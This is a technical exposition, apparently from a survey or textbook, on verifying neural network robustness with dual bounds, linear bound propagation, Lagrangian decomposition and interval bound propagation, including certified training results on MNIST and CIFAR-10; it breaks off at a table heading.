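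Wong and Kolter (2017) used the dual bound to train a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The bound guaranteed that no ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 could push the network's test error above 5.82%. A PGD attack raised the error from 1.80% on unperturbed digits to 4.11%, so the true worst-case error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%.

A network of the same design trained normally did better on unperturbed digits, with an error of 1.07%, but PGD raised its error to 81.68%, and the dual bound certified none of the test images. The only comparable guarantee at the time came from a semidefinite relaxation, which bounded the error on MNIST at 35%.

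Training with the guarantee took about five hours on one graphics processor and 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Some runs failed to converge unless ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first half of training. The term ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ also penalises large weights, and many of the trained filters were sparse or entirely zero. On a harder dataset, photographs of house numbers, the guaranteed upper limit on error was 40.67% even at ε = 0.01, compared with an error of 20.38% on unperturbed images. Later work on certified training often uses bounds that take less computation.

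Training against the bound also tightens it. When Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly, the dual bound was very close to the exact solution on the robustly trained network and much further away on a normally trained one. Salman and colleagues later measured the difference on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers. For the version trained against the bound at ε = 0.1, the dual pass gave an upper bound of 18.32% on the error, and solving linear programs for every neuron lowered this only to 17.24%. For a normally trained version at ε = 0.02, the two figures were 35.11% and 26.41%.

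### The same bound by substitution

One can reach the same numbers without mentioning duality. Within its pre-activation bounds, an unstable ReLU lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. This is the tightest choice because any other valid upper line lies on or above it throughout the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope is free.

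The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, we replace each output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The result never exceeds the margin and is linear in the last hidden layer's pre-activation values. These values are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so we can expand them, collect terms and substitute again. After the first layer, only a linear function of x remains, and its minimum over the box has a closed form.

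For g, the procedure takes one line. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so

g(x) ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − ¼(x₁ − x₂) = (α − ¼)(x₁ − x₂),

and since x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 1, the minimum is −|α − ¼|, as before.

The agreement is exact in general. At every stage, the coefficients of aₖ and zₖ are −ν̂ₖ and −νₖ, and the constants from the upper lines add up to the last sum in J. When ν̂ is positive, the coefficient is negative and the backward pass uses the upper line, with slope u/(u − l); when ν̂ is negative, it uses the lower line, with slope α. Salman and colleagues prove the correspondence for other activation functions too.

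This procedure is called linear bound propagation, or backsubstitution. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, it returns exactly what a linear-programming solver would return if each neuron had only these two lines as constraints. The solver's advantage on the full triangle therefore comes from using both lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, at once.

The method is effective because it collects terms before bounding them. In m, for instance, x₂ appears with coefficient 1 and again, through the upper line, with coefficient −½, and the method combines these into ½ before bounding over the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, attributes the tightness of backward propagation to preserving these linear dependencies.

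### Four methods and their lower slopes

Several groups arrived at linear bound propagation at about the same time, and on ReLU networks their methods differ mainly in the lower slope.

| Method | Lower slope α at an unstable neuron |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | u/(u − l), parallel to the upper line |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1, whichever encloses less area |
| α-CROWN | any value from 0 to 1, found by gradient ascent |

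Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, derived Fast-Lin by substitution. It uses Wong and Kolter's default slope, so the two methods give the same bound. Weng and colleagues reported that on small networks, Fast-Lin's certified radius was within a factor of two to three of the exact radius from Reluplex, and that it ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, where exact radii could not be computed, its radii were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and it ran 33 to 14,000 times faster.

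Singh, Gehr and colleagues designed DeepZ, also from 2018, around a geometric shape called a zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map. Because the two lines are parallel, one can write an unstable neuron's output as a linear function of z plus an error term that varies within a fixed interval. For l = −1 and u = 1, the output is

y = z/2 + ¼ + e/4, with e between −1 and 1.

Each unstable neuron adds one such e as a free variable. Every neuron value is still a linear function of variables that range over a box, so DeepZ can carry the zonotope forward through the network.

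Parallel lines also make the error easy to estimate, because the vertical distance between them is −ul/(u − l) at every z. In a network with one hidden layer, replacing a neuron by either line therefore changes the margin by at most this distance times the absolute value of the neuron's output weight, and the total error is at most the sum of these products. This sum is ½ for both m and g, while the actual error is ½ for m and ¼ for g. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) extends this kind of estimate to several layers and finds that tightness can depend heavily on the weights, depth and width of the trained network.

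CROWN comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They allow the lower slope to differ from the upper one and choose it neuron by neuron. Between l and u, the area between the line αz and the ReLU is

½αl² + ½(1 − α)u².

This is linear in α, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) also uses 0 or 1.

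The gain is largest for lopsided intervals. With l = −0.1 and u = 1, the parallel lines enclose an area of 0.1, while CROWN's lines enclose 0.055, close to the triangle's 0.05. With l = −1 and u = 1, both pairs of lines enclose an area of 1, twice that of the triangle.

On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that the average certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, a gain of 26%. On a four-layer MNIST network the gain was 21%. Running time roughly doubled, to about 17 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 on one processor core. One reason is that when the lines bounding an activation from above and below have different slopes, the upper and lower bounds on the output have different coefficients, so CROWN has to propagate both.

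For a network with n layers of w neurons each, the number of operations in CROWN grows as n²w³. A backward pass that bounds all the neurons of one layer multiplies w-by-w matrices, which takes about w³ operations for each layer it goes back through. Every layer needs its own pass, and the passes for later layers go back through more layers. CROWN is therefore slow for wide networks, but its running time is polynomial and its computation is almost entirely matrix multiplication.

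A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the margin, as g shows. Its unstable neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so the area is ½ for every α and does not determine which slope to use. CROWN breaks the tie with α = 1, which yields −¾, a worse bound than Fast-Lin's −¼. The best slope, ¼, depends on the term −¼(x₁ − x₂) elsewhere in the network, and a rule based only on l and u cannot account for that term.

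### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them for the property at hand. It starts from a rule such as CROWN's and runs the backward pass to get J. It then differentiates J with respect to every α, takes a step in the direction that increases J, and clips any α that has left the interval from 0 to 1. After a fixed number of steps, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes, a final pass with the best slopes gives the bound.

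For g, the derivative of −|α − ¼| is −1 when α is above ¼. If the slope α starts at CROWN's value of 1, each step lowers it towards ¼, and the bound rises from −¾ towards 0.

α-CROWN has to repeat the backward pass as it optimises the bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies these methods to networks that encode data for transmission, presents DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation steps and counts one full backward pass for each step that α-CROWN adds. Xu and colleagues still found α-CROWN ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program, because a graphics processor can run the passes.

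#### Fixed pre-activation bounds

If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes attain the minimum of the linear program. This follows from strong duality, since the slopes and the recursion together cover all the multipliers worth considering. So Fast-Lin returns −¼ for g because of the slope it uses, while the 1.5 for m comes from the triangle relaxation.

Gradient ascent may not find these slopes. The dual of a linear program is a concave maximisation in the multipliers, so it has no inferior local maxima. But α enters as a share of ν̂, and ν̂ in turn depends on the slopes of later layers, so J contains products of slopes. A function of one variable s between −1 and 1 is enough to cause trouble:

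ReLU(ReLU(s) − ½) − ¼s.

Its minimum is −⅛, at s = ½. With slope α₁ for the inner ReLU and α₂ for the outer one, substitution gives

J = −|α₁α₂ − ¼| − ½α₂.

The slopes α₁ = 1 and α₂ = ¼ attain the exact value, −⅛. When α₂ = 0 and α₁ is below ½, the bound is −¼. Gradient ascent stops there because raising α₂ slightly makes the bound worse and changing α₁ has no effect. If it starts at α₁ = 0 and α₂ = ¼, it will move into this region, but from CROWN's starting point, α₁ = α₂ = 1, sufficiently small steps lead to the optimum. Xu and colleagues do not guarantee reaching a global optimum.

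#### Adjusting the pre-activation bounds as well

In practice, α-CROWN also computes l and u by backward passes with their own slopes, so l and u vary with those slopes. Differentiating the final bound through the whole computation gives its gradient with respect to these slopes. A linear program has to keep l and u fixed, because treating them as unknowns would make its constraints nonlinear.

The function g − ReLU(g) shows how changing the slope used to compute pre-activation bounds can tighten the final bound. The function is zero everywhere because g is never negative. Suppose an earlier pass with slope ½ gives the outer neuron pre-activation bounds l = −¼ and u = ¾. The verifier then treats the neuron as unstable and bounds its ReLU above by ¾(g + ¼). The linear program with these bounds returns a lower bound of −3/16, at a point where g = 0. Changing the slope in the earlier pass to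 ¼ raises l to 0, so the neuron becomes stably active and the bound is exactly 0.

Xu and colleagues observed the same effect on a real network. They computed l and u with heuristic slopes and built a linear program from these bounds. Its minimum was well above the bound from the heuristic slopes alone, but α-CROWN quickly produced a higher bound. A new linear program built from the improved l and u then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

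Still, no choice of slopes can give tighter bounds than computing every l and u with linear programs, as Salman and colleagues did in their experiments. For each neuron, the backward pass gives limits no tighter than the linear program's, and looser limits can only enlarge the triangles in later layers.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining error to treating a layer's pre-activation values as if they filled the whole box given by their l and u. If they did, the best slopes would give the exact minimum of any linear function of that layer's outputs. The true set is usually smaller than the box, so the lines have to hold for combinations that no input produces, which also causes the error in m. The mismatch can be much worse when the input set is a Euclidean ball, because in d dimensions the corners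 of the smallest box around a ball are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

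## Lagrangian relaxation of the exact problem

Wong and Kolter's dual starts from the triangle relaxation, so with given pre-activation bounds, its bound cannot be tighter than the triangle program's minimum. Dvijotham and colleagues instead attached multipliers directly to the equations of the exact network. Weak duality does not require convexity, so any multipliers still give a valid bound. For ReLU networks, the best of these bounds equals the triangle program's minimum. The advantages of this approach are that it works for almost any activation function and that the search for multipliers is a concave problem.

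### Splitting the network into single neurons

Let σ be an increasing activation function, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. The exact problem is to minimise Wₙaₙ₋₁ + bₙ subject to zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ and aₖ = σ(zₖ) in every hidden layer. Attach a vector μₖ to the first equation and a vector λₖ to the second, with entries of either sign. (These are new multipliers, unrelated to the μ and λ on the sides of the triangle.) The function to minimise becomes

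Wₙaₙ₋₁ + bₙ + Σ [μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖaₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + λₖ·(aₖ − σ(zₖ))],

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. The input a₀ stays in S, each z stays between its bounds l and u, and each a stays between σ(l) and σ(u). These limits keep the minimum finite for all multipliers, so the coefficients no longer have to vanish as they did in Wong and Kolter's dual.

With the equations gone, no constraint links one neuron to another. Set μₙ = −1 and μ̂ₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁, as in the backward pass. Apart from the constant −Σ μₖ·bₖ, the minimum is then a sum of small independent minima:

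- for the input, −μ̂₀·a₀ over S, which for a box is −μ̂₀·x̂ − ε‖μ̂₀‖₁;
- for each hidden output, (λ − μ̂)a, which is smallest at σ(l) if the coefficient is positive and at σ(u) if it is negative;
- for each hidden pre-activation value, μz − λσ(z) between l and u.

Only the last of these involves the activation function. For an unstable ReLU, the function μz − λσ(z) consists of two straight pieces that meet at z = 0, so its minimum is the smallest of

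μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u.

For a sigmoid, the minimum is at l, at u, or at a point where the derivative vanishes. At such a point σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = μ/λ, which gives

σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2.

These points exist only if μ/λ is positive and at most ¼. The formula for tanh is similar. For max pooling, one assumes each input in turn is the largest and solves a one-dimensional problem for each case.

If an activation has no such formula, Dvijotham and colleagues divide the interval from l to u into short pieces and bound μz and −λσ(z) separately on each. The resulting bound is always valid and approaches the true minimum as the pieces shrink.

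### The maximum of m with one multiplier

To bound m from above, we maximise x₂ + ReLU(z) subject to z = x₁ − x₂, where z lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU already appears in the objective, so one multiplier is enough. The function to maximise is

x₂ + ReLU(z) + μ(z − x₁ + x₂),

and its maximum is the sum of two parts: the maximum of (1 + μ)x₂ − μx₁ over the unit square, and the maximum of ReLU(z) + μz for z between −1 and 1.

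With μ = 0, each part is 1 and the bound is 2, the same as bounding the two terms of m separately. The first part reaches 1 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when z = 1, but no input in the square satisfies both.

With μ = −½, the first part is the maximum of ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is 1. The second is the maximum of ReLU(z) − z/2 = |z|/2, which is ½. The bound is therefore 1.5.

For any μ between −1 and 0, the first part is 1 and the second is the larger of −μ and 1 + μ, so the bound is

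1.5 + |μ + ½|.

Outside this range the bound exceeds 2. No multiplier gives a bound tighter than 1.5, which is also the optimal value of the triangle program, even though the calculation used the exact ReLU.

For g, the same steps with μ between −1 and 0 give a lower bound of −|μ + ¼|. The backward pass gives the same bound with slope α = −μ. At μ = −¼, the bound equals the true minimum, 0.

### Searching for the multipliers

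For fixed values of the a's and z's, the function to minimise is linear in the multipliers. The dual bound is a minimum of such linear functions, so it is concave in the multipliers. It has no gradient at its kinks, so Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method. Each round solves all the small problems, then adds a multiple of the violation zₖ − Wₖaₖ₋₁ − bₖ to μₖ and a multiple of the violation aₖ − σ(zₖ) to λₖ. The new multipliers increase the penalty on those violations.

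The example m shows why the steps must shrink. At the best multiplier, μ = −½, the input part has its maximum at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where x₁ − x₂ = 0, while the other part has its maximum at both z = 1 and z = −1. Either value of z gives a violation of size 1, so the solver moves μ away from −½. With a fixed step size, μ would keep jumping back and forth around −½.

The search can stop after any round and still give a valid bound. Stopping early on the original linear program does not guarantee one, because a feasible point that is not optimal has a value above the program's minimum, and that value can exceed p*.

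The same method can improve the pre-activation bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues start from interval arithmetic, then treat individual neurons as the output and optimize the dual for as long as their computing budget allows. The new l and u narrow the ranges in all the small problems, so optimizing the dual for the margin again can give a tighter bound.

### Discrete inputs and other properties

The relaxation uses the input set S only to minimize a linear function over it, so S does not have to be convex. For example, suppose an attacker can change at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The minimum of c·x over this set is c·x̂ minus ε times the sum of the k largest values of |cᵢ|. In another example, each input is 0 or 1 and marks whether an edge of a graph is present, and the present edges must form a spanning tree, which connects all the nodes without a cycle. A standard minimum spanning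 tree algorithm solves this input problem exactly.

Dvijotham and colleagues also bounded how often a prediction could change over time. Their network used a GitHub repository's history to predict whether the repository would reach more than 40 commits within 250 days. An attacker could alter the input features by up to 3% at each time step. They used the dual to find which predictions the attacker might be able to force at each step, then used dynamic programming to compute an upper bound on the number of changes.

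They tested image classifiers with sigmoid and tanh activations, allowing 300 seconds for each image and rival class. Their upper bounds on the error rate nearly matched the lower bounds from an attack for changes of up to about 2/255 per pixel. The semidefinite method they compared against gave a nontrivial bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. They believed their verified bounds on CIFAR-10 were the first nontrivial ones, although they called that network's quality rather poor.

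### Why the exact equations do not tighten the bound

Two theorems by Salman and colleagues determine how tight this dual can be.

#### Strong duality for the relaxed problem

The first theorem concerns relaxed problems in which each activation lies between a convex function below and a concave function above. If both functions are Lipschitz continuous between l and u, the best multipliers give a bound equal to the relaxed minimum. For the triangle relaxation, this follows from linear programming duality, but curved envelopes such as those of tanh require a separate proof.

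The textbook proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. Verification problems can violate it. In one example, an input s lies between −1 and 1, a first neuron outputs a = ReLU(s), and a second neuron has pre-activation a − 1. If branch and bound restricts the second neuron to its active state, a must be at least 1, so the only feasible point in the first neuron's triangle is the corner (s, a) = (1, 1). The triangle's upper and lower sides meet there, so no feasible point satisfies both of their inequalities strictly.

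So Salman and colleagues instead loosen or shift every constraint by a small amount, collect these amounts in a vector v, and write p(v) for the new minimum. The problem is convex, so p is convex. Because the bounding functions have limited slopes, a small change in one layer causes at most a proportional change in the next, so p(v) can fall below p(0) by at most a constant times the size of v. A convex function with this property has a plane that touches it at v = 0 and never rises above it, and the slopes of this plane give the best multipliers. If p fell like −√v, it would be infinitely steep at zero and no such plane would exist.

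#### Equality of the two duals

The second theorem is that the dual of the exact problem gives the same best bound as the dual of the tightest layer-wise relaxation, which uses the convex and concave envelopes of each activation. The theorem requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same pre-activation value. This is true of any function applied neuron by neuron, and of max pooling with windows that do not overlap. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the result for ReLUs.

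For fixed multipliers, each neuron contributes to the bound the minimum of μz − λa over the points (z, a) on the graph of σ. Every point in the graph's convex hull is a weighted average of points on the graph. Because μz − λa is linear in z and a, its value at a point in the hull is the same weighted average of its values on the graph, so it cannot be lower than all of them. The minimum is therefore the same over the graph and over its hull.

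For an unstable ReLU, the values of μz − λa at the corners of the triangle are μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u, the same three numbers as before. Replacing the exact ReLU with the triangle therefore leaves every dual bound unchanged, including the best one. The same argument applies to the input set. If an attacker can change only k pixels, replacing the set of allowed inputs with its convex hull does not change the dual bound.

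At μ = −½, the two solutions in m, z = −1 and z = 1, correspond to the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) on the graph of the ReLU. Their midpoint is (0, ½), the pair of values in the linear program's solution that a ReLU cannot produce.

Together, the theorems give

best dual bound for the exact problem = minimum of the tightest layer-wise relaxation ≤ p*

for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions and polynomials, among others. A dual can only be tighter if its small problems keep some neurons linked, which makes them harder to solve.

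Dvijotham and colleagues can find p* itself when the network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and S is a sufficiently small Euclidean ball. Their method starts at x̂ and repeats two steps. It computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the current point, then moves to the point at distance ε from x̂ in that direction. This converges to the global minimum. For larger balls, they replace the margin with a quadratic approximation that can be minimised exactly. If the activation's third derivative is bounded, the error grows at most in proportion to ε³. They note that the assumptions rule out most practical networks.

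### Lagrangian decomposition

Two duals with the same best bound can differ in how quickly a solver approaches it. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) derived a dual with only one set of multipliers in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. They start from the relaxed problem and make two copies of each hidden layer's pre-activation values. The copy z′ₖ is the output of the linear step, and zₖ is the input to the activation. Moving the constraint zₖ = z′ₖ into the objective with a multiplier ρₖ splits the network into blocks. The first block contains the input set and the first linear step, and each later block contains one layer of activations and the linear step after it.

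With ρₙ = −1 and ρ̂ₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, each hidden neuron contributes the minimum of ρz − ρ̂a over its triangle. For an unstable neuron this is the smallest of

ρl, 0 and (ρ − ρ̂)u.

Computing ρ̂ takes a backward pass and computing z′ takes a forward pass, so a GPU can bound many neurons at once, and convolutional layers can keep their efficient implementation.

#### Why it converges faster

The formula for one neuron is the same as in Dvijotham and colleagues' dual with μ = ρ and λ = μ̂. Decomposition therefore removes λ from the search by always setting it to μ̂, and this is the best value of λ for any given μ. To see this, consider one neuron's contribution to their dual for an arbitrary λ:

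min of (λ − μ̂)a + min of (μz − λσ(z)).

In the first part, a can take any value from σ(l) to σ(u), regardless of z. The sum of the two minima is therefore at most the value at any z with a = σ(z), where the λ terms cancel and leave μz − μ̂σ(z). The contribution is thus at most the minimum of μz − μ̂σ(z) over z, which is the contribution when λ = μ̂.

If a solver for the older dual stops early, putting its μ into the Lagrangian decomposition gives a bound at least as tight as the solver's own, as Bunel and colleagues prove for ReLU networks. The two bounds are equal at the optimum. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes the switch to the decomposition as restricting the search to part of the dual space that always contains the optimum.

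Bunel and colleagues start from the multipliers ν computed by Wong and Kolter's backward pass, which are also admissible values of ρ and give the bound J exactly. At each neuron, the backward pass picks a best multiplier for the given ν̂ without accounting for how that choice affects earlier layers. The search over ρ can correct this.

It also avoids points where gradient ascent on the slopes can get stuck. For the function ReLU(ReLU(s) − ½) − ¼s, the slopes can get stuck at α₂ = 0, where the bound is −¼ and both multipliers are zero. Lowering the multipliers together from 0 to −¼ raises the bound steadily to −⅛, the true minimum. The inner neuron's multiplier is −α₁α₂ and the outer one's is −α₂, so the slopes can follow this path only if α₁ = 1, but at α₂ = 0 the gradient does not move α₁ toward 1.

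#### Subgradient and proximal solvers

Bunel and colleagues give two solvers. The subgradient solver computes the best corner for every neuron, then adds a multiple of zₖ − z′ₖ to ρₖ. The example of m shows why this solver needs a schedule of step sizes.

The proximal solver adds a penalty to the function being minimised,

‖zₖ − z′ₖ‖²/(2η) for every hidden layer k,

where η > 0 sets its strength. After each approximate minimisation, it adds (zₖ − z′ₖ)/η to ρₖ. In m, where we maximise, the corresponding step is to subtract the penalty. At μ = −½, the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are then no longer optimal, because both disagree with x₁ − x₂ = 0. The solution moves to their midpoint, (0, ½), where the two copies agree, so the multiplier stays at −½.

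With the penalty, checking the corners is no longer enough to solve the inner problem, so the solver uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the corners that minimise it, and moves part of the way towards them. Since the objective is quadratic along this line, a formula gives the best distance to move. The solver goes through the network one layer at a time and makes only a few passes before it updates ρ. To get the final bound, it drops the penalty and evaluates the dual at the current ρ, so the bound is valid even though the earlier minimisations were only approximate.

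### Speed and tightness against a commercial solver

Bunel and colleagues first compared the bounds on CIFAR-10 images, using a small convolutional network trained against PGD at ε = 8/255 and tested at 12/255. Gurobi solved every linear program to optimality on four processors, while the other methods ran on one graphics processor. Gurobi, the slowest method, gave the tightest bounds, and Wong and Kolter's single pass, the fastest, gave the loosest. Bunel and colleagues set the iteration counts so that the three iterative dual methods took about the same time on average. Decomposition with subgradients gave consistently tighter bounds than Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average.

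Setting Gurobi's time limit to the time needed for 400 proximal iterations made its bounds much looser but reduced its running time only modestly, because a single iteration of its algorithm takes so long. On a normally trained network, Dvijotham and colleagues' dual still gave rather loose bounds for some images after 1,040 iterations.

The second experiment used each method to compute lower bounds inside the same branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of one hour per property. The table shows the average time in seconds on three CIFAR-10 networks, with the share of properties that timed out in brackets.

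| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 (10.6%) | 2,912 (50.7%) | 3,007 (54.0%) |
| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 427 (6.5%) | 1,049 (20.0%) | 509 (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 377 (5.8%) | 920 (18.0%) | 390 (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 (5.8%) | 891 (18.0%) | 385 (6.8%) |

The advantage over Gurobi comes partly from hardware. Gurobi ran on one processor and handled one subproblem at a time, while the dual methods handled 200 or 300 at once on a graphics processor. On the deep network, Gurobi averaged about 10 seconds per subproblem and the proximal solver about 0.23 seconds. The dual methods shared the same hardware, so the comparison among them is fairer. Switching from the older dual to decomposition with subgradients cut the average time by 12% to 23%.

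In 2021, De Palma and colleagues combined decomposition with a better rule for choosing which neuron to split, and reported average verification times up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier complete verifiers. In the 2020 experiments, the pre-activation bounds came from interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's pass. Unlike α-CROWN, the dual solvers kept these bounds fixed while improving the final bound.

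## Interval bounds compared with linear relaxations

Many verifiers get their first pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, which needs no multipliers and no backward pass. Interval bound propagation (IBP) continues the same arithmetic to the output to get a lower bound on the margin. Its bounds on an ordinary network are usually far looser than those of linear bound propagation, but they are fast enough to compute at every step of training.

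### One interval per neuron

Suppose each output aᵢ of one layer lies within a radius rᵢ of a centre cᵢ. The next layer's pre-activation values z = Wa + b then have

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The pre-activation bounds are l = Wc + b − |W|r and u = Wc + b + |W|r. Since the ReLU never decreases, the layer's outputs lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and these limits give the centre and radius for the next step. The procedure starts with c = x̂ and a radius of ε in every coordinate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use this form because it takes two matrix multiplications per layer, while propagating the two limits directly takes four. The same steps work for sigmoid, tanh and any other activation function that never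 decreases.

IBP's bounds are exact for the first layer. After that, IBP treats a layer's outputs as if they could vary independently within their intervals, which loses precision even when every neuron is stable. For example, suppose a layer maps (s, t) to (s + t, s − t), with biases large enough to keep both neurons active. Applying it twice gives (2s, 2t) plus constants, so an input radius of ε becomes 2ε, but IBP doubles the radius at each layer to get 4ε. After ten such pairs of layers, its intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bound propagation is exact here because it collects terms before bounding them.

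If all neurons between two linear layers are stably active, the true radius is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. The two are equal if the products summed in each entry of W₂W₁ never have opposite signs, because then nothing cancels.

### Neither method always wins

On the unit square, x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) both range from 0 to 1, so IBP's upper bound on m is 2, compared with 1.5 from the triangle program. IBP ignores that both terms depend on x₂.

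For g, the ReLU is at least 0 and −¼(x₁ − x₂) is at least −¼, so IBP gives a lower bound of −¼. This equals Fast-Lin's bound and is tighter than CROWN's −¾, although IBP requires less computation than either.

A single neuron shows the cause. If s lies between −1 and 1, the minimum of ReLU(s) is 0, and IBP finds it. At s = −1, Fast-Lin's lower line, s/2, falls to −½, and CROWN's falls to −1. A sloping line follows the input more closely, but it allows negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

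Setting the slope of the lower line to α = 0 preserves that fact. Suppose we take all the pre-activation bounds from IBP and run the backward pass with α = 0 at every unstable neuron. Each lower line is at least ReLU(l) throughout the interval, and each upper line is at most ReLU(u). Replacing a layer's outputs by these lines therefore cannot lower the minimum below the one IBP computes for that layer. Repeating the argument layer by layer back to the input shows that the final bound is at least as tight as IBP's. The bound is again −¼ for g, and it is 1.5 instead of 2 for m. With these pre-activation bounds, the best slopes never give a looser bound than IBP, but a fixed rule such as CROWN's can.

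Tang uses a different safeguard that works with any slopes. His algorithm computes both interval and linear bounds for the same neuron, then keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. This adds little computation because interval bounds are so quick to compute.

### Cost and the CROWN-IBP hybrid

For a network with n layers of w neurons, IBP takes about 2nw² multiplications, roughly as many as two forward passes. CROWN also runs backward passes for the hidden neurons, so its number of multiplications grows as n²w³. For seven layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN takes about 3,500 times as many multiplications as IBP.

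The difference in speed matters most in training, which computes bounds for every image repeatedly. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training images for a small convolutional network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP training 3.5 seconds and training against a seven-step PGD attack 8.5 seconds. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even though it used random projections to reduce computation.

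CROWN-IBP, a hybrid from 2020, takes the bounds of all hidden layers from IBP and runs the linear backward pass only for the final margins. This makes the computation grow linearly with depth instead of quadratically (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*). Tang's algorithm lets the user choose, for each layer, how many layers back to substitute. Choosing zero everywhere gives IBP, going back to the input from the last layer alone gives CROWN-IBP, and doing so from every layer gives CROWN.

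The three methods give different upper bounds for the earlier example ReLU(m(x) − 1.2), which is zero on the whole square. CROWN bounds the outer neuron's input between −1.2 and 0.3, as the linear program does. Its upper line is then 0.2m, which is at most 0.3. IBP bounds m between 0 and 2, so l = −1.2 and u = 0.8, and it returns 0.8. CROWN-IBP starts from the same l and u as IBP but uses the upper line they define, 0.4m. Substituting through the inner ReLU shows that m is at most 1.5, so CROWN-IBP returns 0.6.

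### Training against interval bounds

Wong and Kolter's training loss, log(1 + Σ exp(−J_j)), can be computed from any lower bounds J_j on the margins. Gowal and colleagues computed these bounds with interval bound propagation (IBP) and made a few changes to get the training to work.

Gowal et al. train networks with interval bound propagation (IBP) and bound the margin between the correct logit and a rival's directly, rather than bounding each logit separately. Suppose the correct logit is h + 0.1 and the rival's is h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the logits separately gives a margin of at least 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, while subtracting first gives the exact margin, 0.1. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss, starting with all the weight on the ordinary loss and moving half of it to the IBP loss during training. They also start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly,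 a schedule their experiments showed was necessary.

Training with interval bounds gave better results than methods with tighter bounds in most settings. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the verified upper bound on the error rate fell from 78.22%, the best earlier result, to 67.96%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where Wong and Kolter's approach still did better. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and proved an error rate of at most 93.87% at ε = 1/255. Always guessing the same one of the 1,000 classes would give an error rate of 99.9%, but the network already misclassified 84.04% of the unperturbed images.

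IBP was also fairly tight on networks trained with it. The next table compares its upper bound on the error rate with the bound from a mixed-integer solver allowed ten minutes per image.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The formula for the radius suggests why. The loss falls when |W|r shrinks, but because the formula takes absolute values, terms that would cancel in the network's output all add to the radius. Training therefore favours weights for which |W₂||W₁| is close to |W₂W₁|, and for such weights ignoring dependence loosens IBP's bounds only a little. In a small experiment with two-dimensional inputs, Gowal and colleagues plotted the network's possible outputs and IBP's box around them. The box was very loose at first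 and tightened during training.

### The paradox of certified training

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on a network's worst-case loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation that tighter bounds produce better networks. They trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they applied all five relaxations to one normally trained network, plotted the share of certified images against ε for each, and took the area under the curve.

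| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
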